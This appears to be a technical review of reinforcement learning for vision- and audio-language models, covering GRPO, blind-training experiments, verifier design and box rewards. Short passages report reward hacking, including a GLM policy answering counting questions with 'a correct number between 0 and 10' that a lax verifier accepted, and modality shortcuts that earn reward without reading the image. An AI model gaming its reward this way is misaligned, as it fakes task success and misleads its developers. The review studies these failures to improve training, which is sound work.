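# Reinforcement learning for vision-language and audio-language models: rewards, sampling and stability

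## How reinforcement learning trains a model that sees or hears

Vision-language models and audio-language models are language models that take an image, a video or a sound recording together with text, and answer in text. After a long first phase of training on existing material, developers often add reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers adapted the method from text-only models with few changes, and several teams report that it fails in additional ways when the question includes an image or a recording. Most of the controlled experiments use open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest systems.

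### From human preferences to checkable answers

The first rewards came from human judgement. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing and robotic agents from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT applied the approach to a large language model (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*). People compared answers, a second network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and those predictions served as rewards for training the language model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs less compute and that most multimodal work has since adopted. *DeepSeekMath* still used a trained reward model to score answers.

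A year later the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced that model with rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the policy was rewarded only for a correct final answer and for the required layout. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed reward hacking in large runs, where the policy gained reward by exploiting faults in the scoring without doing the task better.

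This approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, quickly spread to images. By April 2025, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had surveyed versions for object recognition, image segmentation and video in *Reinforced MLLM*, and they criticized most of these for still reasoning as text-only models do. Larger models followed. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes one with 106 billion parameters from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes models of up to 235 billion from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen's reinforcement learning first uses about 30,000 text and image questions with mechanically checkable answers, then a second stage combines rules with judge models. *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) applies the approach to audio, using multiple-choice questions such as which background sound is audible beneath a conversation.

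### How an image or a sound enters the model

A text-only language model cuts its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each. Turning an image into similar vectors takes two extra components, an encoder and a projector. The encoder is a network that turns pixels into vectors. In Qwen2.5-VL, the model used in many of the published experiments, it works on patches 14 pixels wide (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The projector joins neighbouring vectors and maps them into the same space as the language model's token vectors. Each block of two by two patches becomes one visual token, so a picture of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches and 256 visual tokens. The language model then handles these "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Some designs differ in detail; Qwen3-VL, for example, also adds visual features directly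 to the first three layers of the language model.

Models process sound in a similar way. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that resamples a recording to 16,000 values per second and computes a spectrogram, which gives the strength of the signal in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then compresses the spectrogram sixteenfold in time, to one vector per 160 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech occupy about 62 positions in the context. The model's Thinker component processes these vectors and generates text, and its Talker component turns the Thinker's output into speech.

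The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. We write it as $\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the answer $o$ given the question $q$ and the image or recording $I$. The only change from a text-only model is that the policy is also conditioned on $I$. Its actions are still text tokens, chosen one after another.

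Adding images changes the training code. Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) built a training program from scratch for *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*. It reserves placeholder tokens where the image belongs, passes text and pixels through the model together, and keeps only the probabilities of the response tokens. The pixels have to go through again at every update because the policy has changed. The team also froze the encoder and the projector, since training them on a few thousand examples slowed the run without a significant gain. With both frozen, reward can change how the language model uses the visual vectors, but it can't recover details that the encoder has discarded.

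### One step of GRPO

A training step begins with a question and its image. The current policy generates a group of $G$ complete answers, called rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. A verifier, which is a rule or model that checks answers, gives each rollout a reward. PPO would compare these rewards with the predictions of a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO instead compares each rollout's reward with the group average, so it doesn't need the second network.

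Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) write out the version for images in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. With a single clipping limit, the optimiser maximises

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],\qquad
L_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\Big\}
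$$

with

$$
r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,I,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,I,o_{i,<t})},\qquad
\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.
$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and over the groups sampled for them.
- $L_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th rollout, averaged over its tokens, which $t$ counts from first to last.
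- $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ its $t$-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ everything before that token.
- $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\hat A_i$ its advantage: how far the reward lies above or below the group's mean, in standard deviations.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollouts, $\pi_\theta$ the policy under revision, and $r_{i,t}$ the ratio of their probabilities for one token.
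- $\epsilon$ limits how far that ratio can usefully move.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty for drifting away from it.

The ratio starts at 1 and changes when the program makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, as DeepSeek did when it split 8,192 rollouts into 16 smaller batches. Clipping then removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy gave a token probability 0.50. Raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.60 if the token is in an above-average rollout, and lowering it helps only down to 0.40 if the rollout is below average.

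KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens $v$, it equals $\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$, which is zero when the two are identical. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it from the sampled token alone as $x-\log x-1$, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. A token whose probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.6 adds a penalty of about 0.19 times $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001, while *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations set it to zero. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a vision-language recipe, omits the penalty.

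### A group of five rollouts

For example, the policy is given a photograph of a café and asked how many red chairs it shows. The reference answer is 3. The policy writes five rollouts, and a rule that compares the final number with the reference gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.4. The squared distance from the mean is 0.36 for each correct rollout and 0.16 for each wrong one, which adds up to 1.2. The variance is therefore 1.2/5 = 0.24, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.49. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $(1-0.4)/0.49=+1.22$, and each wrong one has an advantage of $(0-0.4)/0.49=-0.82$.

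*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the standard deviation this way, with division by the size of the group. Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do for samples, would give +1.10 and −0.73. *OR Else* (2026) counts this convention, along with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the things on which the estimate depends. The proportion of correct rollouts matters more:

| Correct rollouts out of five | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
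|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

A correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is the only one in its group than when several others are also correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to questions whose rollouts nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. Without the division, however, a hard question with a rare correct answer counts for less. If all five answers are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

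One of the correct rollouts might read: "Let me look carefully. Two red chairs stand by the window and one by the door, so the total is 3." The words "two" and "window" describe the photograph, while "Let me look carefully" is filler that would be about as probable if the image were blank. All of these tokens have the same advantage, +1.22. So does every token of the other correct rollout, even if that one counted four red chairs and reached 3 only by subtracting one for no good reason. If a rollout located all three chairs but then answered 4, every token in it has an advantage of −0.82, including those that describe the chairs accurately. The factor $1/|o_i|$ gives a token in a long rollout less weight than a token in a short one, but within a rollout it gives observation and filler the same weight.

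Zhou and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. It also exists in text-only training, but it is harder with images because few tokens seem to depend on them. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the policy's next-token predictions for the true image with those for a damaged copy, and found the difference concentrated in a small fraction of tokens. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) made a similar measurement on geometry problems by removing the image. The reasoning tokens ranked between the top 2% and the top 3% accounted for 9.2% of the total dependence, compared with 1% if it were spread evenly. These scores show where the image changes a prediction, but not whether the model has read the image correctly. The remaining tokens also matter for training. When *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) restricted the update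 to image-dependent tokens, the results were worse than with ordinary GRPO on all tokens.

Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO, then sorted 200 of its wrong answers by hand. They found that 67% came from misreading the image, for instance attaching a label to the wrong side of a triangle. They blame the training objective, which gives the model no incentive for grounding, meaning basing its answers on what the image or sound contains. The count alone does not establish this cause, because a weak encoder could produce the same pattern.

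### What "unstable" can mean

Researchers call a training run unstable for at least five reasons, and fixing one problem can cause another. The clearest sign of instability is a fall in reward. Wang and colleagues saw this in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model's accuracy on the training questions collapsed late in the run.

A second meaning concerns entropy, the spread of the policy's next-token probabilities: $H=-\sum_v P(v)\log P(v)$. When entropy is near zero, the policy writes almost the same answer every time, and the rollouts in a group differ too little to compare. If entropy keeps rising, token choice becomes close to random. Wang and colleagues observed this rise when they gave too much weight to an extra term that rewards dependence on the image. The collapse came from that added term, so it is poor evidence that images destabilise plain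 GRPO.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that a bonus for high entropy, meant to stop entropy from falling too low, led to garbled text and then to collapse. Restricting sampling to the most probable tokens also raised the risk of garbled text over time.

Sometimes training runs differ from each other even though each one shows no problems by itself. Ma and colleagues found that response length was highly sensitive to the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and they recommend reporting the average of three independent runs. The GLM developers also found that small changes in setup produced large differences in reasoning depth and style.

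The last meaning is the hardest to notice because the training reward goes up. In one case of reward hacking, from a GLM pilot run of more than 500 iterations, the policy answered counting questions with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and a lax model-based verifier accepted it.

None of the five requires an image. *DeepSeek-R1*, a text-only project, reports reward hacking under prolonged training against a preference model, incoherent output at a high sampling temperature, and possible instability when the clipping limit is too loose. The GLM developers compared the two kinds of model more directly and observed that KL divergence usually rises faster in vision-language models than in text-only ones. The faster rise is not in itself a failure, though. When the developers penalised KL divergence, the model's capabilities suffered noticeably, so they removed the penalty.

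### Where another modality adds difficulty

An image or a recording complicates the training step in three ways. First, checking the answer is harder because the right comparison depends on the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* points out that "43" and "43.0" are equal in a mathematics problem but not in a transcription of printed text. Second, sampling useful groups is less efficient because a rollout can go wrong in perception before any reasoning starts. *MIRL* (2026) names poor sampling efficiency as a critical bottleneck of vision-language training. Third, training has to keep the answer dependent on the image or recording, a problem that text-only training does not pose in the same form. A policy that takes a modality shortcut, earning its reward from the wording of the question alone, satisfies the GRPO objective as fully as one that reads the image. *HopChain* (2026) cites evidence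 that trained models still rely too heavily on textual cues.

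## Choosing questions that require the image

Developers first decide which questions to train on, because some are easier than others to answer without using the image. In blind training, they repeat the run with the images removed or replaced by blank ones, then compare the two models to measure how much the images contribute.

### Training without the images

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on Geometry3K, a collection of school geometry problems with diagrams. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on 1,288 problems, with its image encoder frozen, and rewarded only correct answers. They trained three models under each of four conditions, in which questions came with the real diagram, a caption, no image, or a plain grey canvas. Another copy of the 3B model wrote the captions without seeing the questions. The team tested all the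 models on 601 other problems. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of these with the diagram and 6.8% without it.

| Shown with the question in training | Gain when tested with the diagram (points) | Gain when tested without any image (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +23.8 | +3.6 |
| Caption | +17.1 | +3.7 |
| No image | +13.7 | +4.4 |
| Grey canvas | +12.5 | +3.2 |

The model gained 52% as much with grey canvases as with real diagrams, and 57% as much with no image. At 7 billion parameters, real diagrams added 24.8 points and grey canvases added 19.3, or 78% as much. The 78% figure comes from one run per condition and has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 92%.

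As the middle and right-hand columns show, the model trained on grey canvases gained 12.5 points when tested with the diagram but only 3.2 without an image. Most of its improvement depended on seeing diagrams, even though it had trained without them. This happened because Qwen2.5-VL could already read diagrams to some extent. Suppose a diagram labels two sides of a right triangle 6 and 8, and the question asks for the third. An untrained model may read both labels correctly and then make a mistake in the algebra. Blind training can reward careful algebra on other problems, because the untrained model gets some answers right even with a grey canvas (9% on the test problems). At test, the model still needs the picture to find the 6 and the 8 before it can apply its better algebra.

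Some of the gain could come from learning to state an answer in a form the grader accepts. Ye and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 497 questions on which the untrained model had already given a readable answer. On these questions, training with grey canvases still produced 51% of the gain from training with real diagrams, so formatting can't account for most of the gain.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. They trained the same two models on Geometry3K and averaged their scores over four other visual mathematics benchmarks. The 3B model gained 5.0 points when trained with real images and 2.5 with blank ones, and the 7B model gained 2.6 and 2.3. Blank images gave about half the gain at 3B and 86% at 7B, close to Ye and colleagues' shares. The 7B model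 gained 3.3 points when each question came with a randomly chosen wrong image. That is 0.7 points more than with the right images, but the difference may be noise, since Ye and colleagues' three runs with real diagrams differed by up to 2.5 points on Geometry3K.

One remedy is to discard questions that a model can answer from the text alone. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to select about 8,000 physics problems that need their image, then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them with either the real images or black ones. They tested the model on 1,000 problems, each written in four versions that gradually move the same information from the text into the picture. Accuracy on the text-only version rose from 9.9% to 18.3% after training with real images and to 20.9% with black ones. On the version with everything in the picture, it rose from 6.4% to 10.8% and 13.0%. The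 gap between the two versions widened from 3.5 points to 7.5 and 7.9, so neither run made the model better at getting information from pictures relative to text.

Xiang and colleagues explain this by arguing that a problem may be unsolvable without its image, yet thousands of similar problems still share formula templates, typical ranges of answers and sets of options that hint at the answer. They tested the explanation by deleting text from the training questions. Blind training raised the 4B model's score on MathVerse, a benchmark of diagram-based mathematics, by at most 26.6 points when a quarter of the text was deleted, and by almost nothing when all of it was. Training with real images helped more than blind training on some benchmarks, notably two physics collections called PhyX and OlympiadBench, so the result depends on the material. Even so, labelling individual questions as "needs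 the image" does not guarantee that a model will learn from the images.

### Removing the images only at test

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an apparently stronger result. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with images on ViRL39K, a collection of about 39,000 visual reasoning questions, and removed the images only at test time. The model trained with DAPO averaged 55.8% over six benchmarks with images, 55.4% with blank images and 56.3% with text alone. The model trained with GRPO fell from 62.0% with images to 59.8% with blank images and 58.3% with text alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had turned the models into "blind reasoners", and use this to motivate a new training objective.

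Blind training shows whether the gain was learned from the training images, while this experiment, which removes images at test, shows whether the finished model uses them. Ye and colleagues found that a model can learn little from its training images and still rely heavily on the images it gets at test.

That explains only part of the apparent disagreement, because Ye and colleagues also removed images at test time. Their 7B model, trained on real diagrams, fell from 48.3% to 12.5% on Geometry3K when a grey canvas replaced the diagram. Gao and colleagues' GRPO model fell only from 40.2% to 37.8% on the same benchmark with a blank image. The difference in training questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Ye and colleagues also trained a 7B model on ViRL39K for 30 steps, and it scored at least 20 points higher on held-out questions with images than without.

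Zhang and colleagues' results support Ye and colleagues. With blank test images, the average score of Zhang and colleagues' GRPO-trained 7B model fell 22.8 points, from 53.5% to 30.7%. The untrained model lost 21.7 points, so training had not made the model less dependent on images. On MathVista, a mixed benchmark of charts, diagrams and photographs, the trained model dropped from 70.0% to 33.4%, while Gao and colleagues' GRPO model went from 65.5% to 64.8%. Gao and colleagues don't report how their untrained model scores without the real images, so their figures can't show that reinforcement learning caused the model to rely so little on them.

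One of Gao and colleagues' published examples is another reason for caution. The question is about a bar chart, and the model's text-only answer gives sales figures for bars labelled "Mill", "Cop" and "Dot". The same figures appear in its answer with the real chart. They call the figures hallucinated, but a model is very unlikely to guess arbitrary labels and numbers correctly. The model may have memorised the benchmark question, or it may have received the image after all. Gemini-3-Pro could also have added the figures when the team used it to shorten the transcripts. Until someone reproduces the result, the large drops in the other two studies are the better guide to how these models behave.

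### Reading a value and finding a target

A benchmark score mixes many abilities, so Ye and colleagues built tests that separate them. Each test image is a plot or a table, and each question asks for a value in it. In the easiest version for coordinate plots, an arrow marks the point to read. A harder version gives only the point's name, so the model has to locate it. The hardest version, which they call discovery, describes the point only by a relation, such as having the smallest y-coordinate, so the model must identify the point before reading its position.

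For the arrow and name versions, the team made pairs of images that differ in one fact. Both images come with the same question but have different correct answers, and the model scores only if it gets both right. A model that ignores the image and always gives its most probable answer will answer both the same way, so its pair accuracy is zero. Lucky guesses can't inflate the score as they can on a multiple-choice benchmark.

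Training on Geometry3K mostly improved how well the models read marked values. The 3B model's pair accuracy on marked points started at 32.0% and rose by 14.3 points with real diagrams and 13.8 with grey canvases. Its accuracy on named points started at 45.5%. It rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams, which the team's test found statistically equivalent to no change, and fell by 2.8 with grey canvases. The 7B model's accuracy on named points rose by 3.5 points with real diagrams, with a confidence interval above zero, but grey canvases had no detectable effect.

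Longer training made things worse. In two further runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps with real diagrams throughout, this time training the image encoder too.

| Step | Geometry3K accuracy, runs 1 and 2 | Pair accuracy on named points, runs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5%, 17.5% | 45.5%, 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1%, 42.8% | 47.7%, 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3%, 49.6% | 45.0%, 44.7% |
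| 400 | 43.6%, 45.3% | 40.7%, 41.3% |

By the end, the model was much better at geometry problems but worse at finding a named point in a plot. The benchmark score did not show this decline, or how many individual results changed. In the first run, 137 of the 601 problems switched between right and wrong after step 100, for a net gain of three.

These runs differed from the 100-step ones in length, question filtering and reward, as well as in having an unfrozen encoder, so the experiment shows that grounding can decline under this recipe but not which difference is responsible. The declines may not come from the images at all. The three models trained on grey canvases with a frozen encoder lost many of the same named-point pairs. All three were wrong in 40 cases, and in 39 of them they gave the same wrong answer, most often 1 where the correct answer was −1. In 29 of those 39 cases, at least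 one model trained on real diagrams made the same mistake.

### An audit before training

Ye and colleagues also describe a check that a developer can run before training. For each question, the model to be trained writes 16 answers with the image and 16 without it, at a sampling temperature of 1, and the training verifier marks them all. If 12 are correct with the image and 3 without, the success rates are 75% and 19%, so the image raises the success rate on that question by 56 percentage points.

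The model should answer a useful training question correctly more often with the image than without it. Its success rate with the image should also be strictly between zero and one, so that some groups have mixed rewards. Ye and colleagues used the audit to describe their data, not to filter it. On average, the image raised the success rate by 12.6 points on ViRL39K and by 24.9 points on questions they built themselves.

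Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate for a single question. When the true success rate is one half, each measured rate has a standard error of 12.5 points and the difference has one of about 18, so a small positive difference may be chance. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more reliable, and they require fewer answers than a full audit, which would take about 1.25 million for 39,000 questions.

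For multiple-choice questions a developer also has to allow for guessing. Ye and colleagues define chance-corrected blind retention as

$$
\rho_{\text{blind}}=\frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c},
$$

where $a_{\text{image}}$ and $a_{\text{blind}}$ are the accuracies with and without the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from random guessing. For questions with $k$ options, $c$ is the average of $1/k$, and for free-form answers it is zero. A value near 1 means that the model keeps nearly all of its above-chance performance without the image, and a value near 0 means that it keeps almost none. These are the results for the untrained 3B model on the multiple-choice questions of three benchmarks:

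| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse (diagram mathematics) | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

BLINK and MathVerse have similar blind scores before correcting for chance. But BLINK's blind score of 40.9% is only about three points above the 37.7% expected from guessing, while MathVerse's is more than 13 points above chance. Questions like BLINK's are therefore a better choice for a developer who wants material that depends on the image.

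Retention becomes unreliable when accuracy with the image is close to chance, because the denominator is then small. This is why BLINK's retention has a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.45. Retention also depends on the value chosen for chance accuracy, $c$. On HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, it is 0.79 with $c = 0$ and −0.26 with $c = 0.5$.

Repeated blind attempts also help identify lucky guesses by the strongest models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, tests GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks with and without their images or videos. The model scored 53.6% with them and 6.6% without. It passed 67 tasks at least once in three blind attempts but only four on all three, so most of its blind successes were lucky guesses, often on questions with two possible answers. The comparison shows that this model needs the images or videos at test time,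 but not what it learned from images in training.

An audit measures the model before training, but the policy may learn regularities in the text during training. A short training run without the images, alongside the real one, can catch this.

### Scenes that differ in one fact

Ye and colleagues then built questions that should be nearly impossible to answer without the image. In one example, the image is a coordinate plot with eight labelled points, and the task is to find the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the twin image, K8 has moved to (6, −1) and is still the lowest point, so the answer is 6. K8 isn't named in the question, so the wording gives no clue to the answer or to which point matters.

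A third of the pairs work this way. In another third, the change makes a different point the lowest, so the model has to switch targets. In the rest, the image changes but the answer does not, so a model can't succeed by reacting to every difference. The 720 scene descriptions yielded 2,880 training questions. Half ask for a coordinate, as above, and half ask only for the label of the point that fits the relation. Each twin is a separate training question with its own group of rollouts, and the reward is the same as in an ordinary run, half for correctness and half for format. Without images, the untrained 7B model got 133 of 46,080 attempts right, or 0.3%.

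All the training scenes had 8 or 12 points, and the main test used new scenes with 20. Before generating these scenes, the team set numerical criteria for a valid test. One was that an image caption written by a 72B model that had not seen the question must not be enough to answer it. The 20-point scenes met this criterion, but the new 8-point and 12-point scenes failed because their captions often revealed the answer. Another criterion was that simple classifiers must not be able to tell the twin images apart from file size or image statistics.

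The untrained 7B model answered 42.5% of the 20-point questions correctly. This rose to 74.0% after 30 steps of ordinary GRPO and 87.5% after 100 steps. Two other 100-step runs finished at about the same level. The training reward passed 97% by step 13, but accuracy on test scenes kept rising until about step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have lost much of the benefit. The encoder and projector were frozen, so the whole gain came from better use of the same visual vectors.

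Three controls help explain where the gain came from. The first replaced the test images with grey canvases, and the trained model then answered none of the 200 questions correctly. The untrained model also scored zero without images, so this result shows only that the questions can't be answered without them.

Next, Ye and colleagues trained models on grey canvases and tested them with real images, using four random seeds and comparing the models at step 30. Training on real images raised accuracy by 32 points on average, while training on grey canvases lowered it by about 3. On Geometry3K, by contrast, blind training had recovered most of the 7B model's gain. The grey-trained models earned almost no reward for correctness, about 3% by step 30, so they had little to learn from. The design was meant to produce this, but it means the two groups differed in how much reward they received as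 well as in what they saw.

A further experiment removed this difference. The models saw the real images, and the prompt also included the 72B model's caption, from which they could often read the answer. Their correctness reward reached 97 to 99% by step 30, just as in ordinary training on the scenes. But when tested with the image alone, they had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for models trained without captions. Even when tested with captions, they scored at most 65.5%, below every model trained on images alone. This is the study's strongest evidence that a question has to require the image, because both groups had the same images, reward and number of steps, and differed only in whether they were trained with captions.

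The skill carried over to some related tasks. Pair accuracy on an earlier, separate set of named-point questions rose from 76.8% to 94.8% after 100 steps. At step 30, the gain was 16.2 points with real images and 0.2 with grey ones. Scores for reading marked points in other plots and looking up values in tables changed by at most 5.3 points. The table task had little room to improve because the untrained model already scored 99.3%.

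### Mixing constructed and ordinary questions

Training only on coordinate plots has a cost. Ye and colleagues varied the share of constructed questions in a 30-step run of the 7B model and filled the rest with ViRL39K questions:

| Share of constructed questions | Gain on 20-point scenes (points) | Accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 54.8% |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9% |
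| Two thirds | +27.0 | 52.2% |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9% |

The untrained model scored 50.9% on the ViRL39K questions. Ordinary training improved that score but left the model no better at finding points. Training only on constructed questions made the model better at finding points but lowered its ViRL39K score. Most of the drop was on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 64.0% to 32.5%, possibly because the constructed set contained none. The one-third mixture got more than 80% of the full gain on the scenes and stayed level with the untrained model on MathVista and BLINK. That mixture is a sensible starting point, although each row of the table comes from a single run and the best share could well differ for other material.

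### How far the findings reach

Changing one fact in an image produces good training data only if the questions exercise the particular skill a developer wants. Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model for 120 steps on a second constructed set of 3,000 pairs, built from three question templates. Four versions of this training made the model 15 to 23 points better at reading marked values, but none made it better at finding named points. The 3B model improved on the main set, from 24.5% to 54.5% on 20-point scenes after 30 steps, so its size was not the obstacle.

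The successful set consists of synthetic plots, where a program has every coordinate and can change any of them. Photographs and recordings don't allow this control, and nobody has yet shown that the approach produces comparable gains on them. All the models trained in these studies are from Alibaba's Qwen family and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues also tested models from two other families, Google's Gemma-3 and the open InternVL3-9B, with and without images, but did not train them.

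The problem may persist in larger models. In both studies that compared 3B and 7B models on Geometry3K, blind training recovered a greater share of the gain at 7B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a larger model more often reaches the right answer without the image, which gives GRPO more correct answers to reinforce. In their tests with blank images, the untrained 7B model solved 9.7% of Geometry3K problems and the 3B model 7.6%. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and none of these teams tried blind training on a model larger than 7B.

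## Checking answers correctly across many kinds of visual task

A question that requires the image is still bad training material if the verifier grades its answers incorrectly. For text mathematics, it is often enough to extract the final number and compare it with the reference. Visual tasks can also require transcriptions, boxes around objects, clicks on a screen or free-form descriptions, and a rule that works for one kind of task can be wrong for another. For example, accepting "43" for "43.0" is right in arithmetic but wrong in transcription.

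### Matching the check to the task

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a reward system with a separate verifier for each domain. Some verifiers return only 0 or 1, and others give partial credit. Several use a language model as a judge to check whether the answer matches the reference.

| Task | How the verifier scores an answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers within a tolerance; other answers by exact match or a judge |
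| Physics, chemistry | As in mathematics, but a judge decides if the answer has units |
| Charts | Numbers within a relative tolerance, except years; words by exact match, then a judge |
| Text recognition | Edit distance from the reference text |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes that overlap the reference by more than a threshold |
| Screen control | The chosen action, plus box overlap for its target |
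| General and spatial questions | Exact match, then a judge |
| Long documents | A judge compares the meaning |

The exception for years is easy to overlook. A tolerance of 1% is reasonable for reading a bar's height, but with it a verifier would accept 1995 when the correct year is 2015.

The verifier has to find the answer before it can compare it with the reference. The GLM developers found that language models often extracted answers inaccurately across varied questions, especially when an answer looped or ran very long. They required the policy to put its final answer between two special marker tokens, and compared only the text between them. The usual LaTeX box command was too ambiguous for screen control, where an answer can be a complex function call. They also recommend testing each verifier on the kinds of output its domain produces, as programmers test other code.

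A model can also earn reward by guessing correctly. The GLM developers rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in questions where the answer was unique, while *Youtu-VL* discarded multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

Reference answers can also cause checking errors, but cleaning the data helps only in some domains. For *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) assembled 600,000 training questions from 59 datasets. They used a language model to standardise the references by removing units and currency signs, converting numbers to decimals and discarding notation that their verifiers couldn't handle. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised the average score on knowledge and recognition benchmarks from 62.5 to 64.6, but changed the chart and science averages by only 0.1. A separate filter for ambiguous or unverifiable questions raised the spatial average by 1.9 points and lowered the science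 average by 1.8.

### Partial credit for boxes and text

The standard measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference is a 10 by 10 square and the policy's box is the same size but 2 units too far to the right. The boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 units of area and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120 = 0.67. The answer would pass with a threshold of 0.5 but not with 0.7.

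Other reward designs avoid the single cut-off. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, use the IoU itself as the reward when the policy has to find one described object. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines four parts: a weight of 0.1 for correct format, 0.4 for reaching an IoU of 0.5, 0.3 for reaching 0.75, and 0.2 for the IoU itself. Here is what a correctly formatted answer would earn under each rule, taking the four parts as a weighted sum:

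| Rule | Shifted by 1 (IoU 0.82) | Shifted by 2 (IoU 0.67) | Shifted by 5 (IoU 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IoU itself | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Four weighted parts | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

If every box in a group is shifted by 1 or 2, a threshold of 0.5 gives them all the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. The graded rules still favour the better boxes, but they can magnify small differences because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. A group split evenly between IoUs of 0.95 and 0.96 has advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a group split evenly between complete failure and complete success. A difference of 0.01 may be smaller than the error in the human annotation.

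IoU is also zero for every box that doesn't overlap the target, however far away it is. For pointing and locating objects, the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) uses either IoU or a reward that falls as the distance to the target grows.

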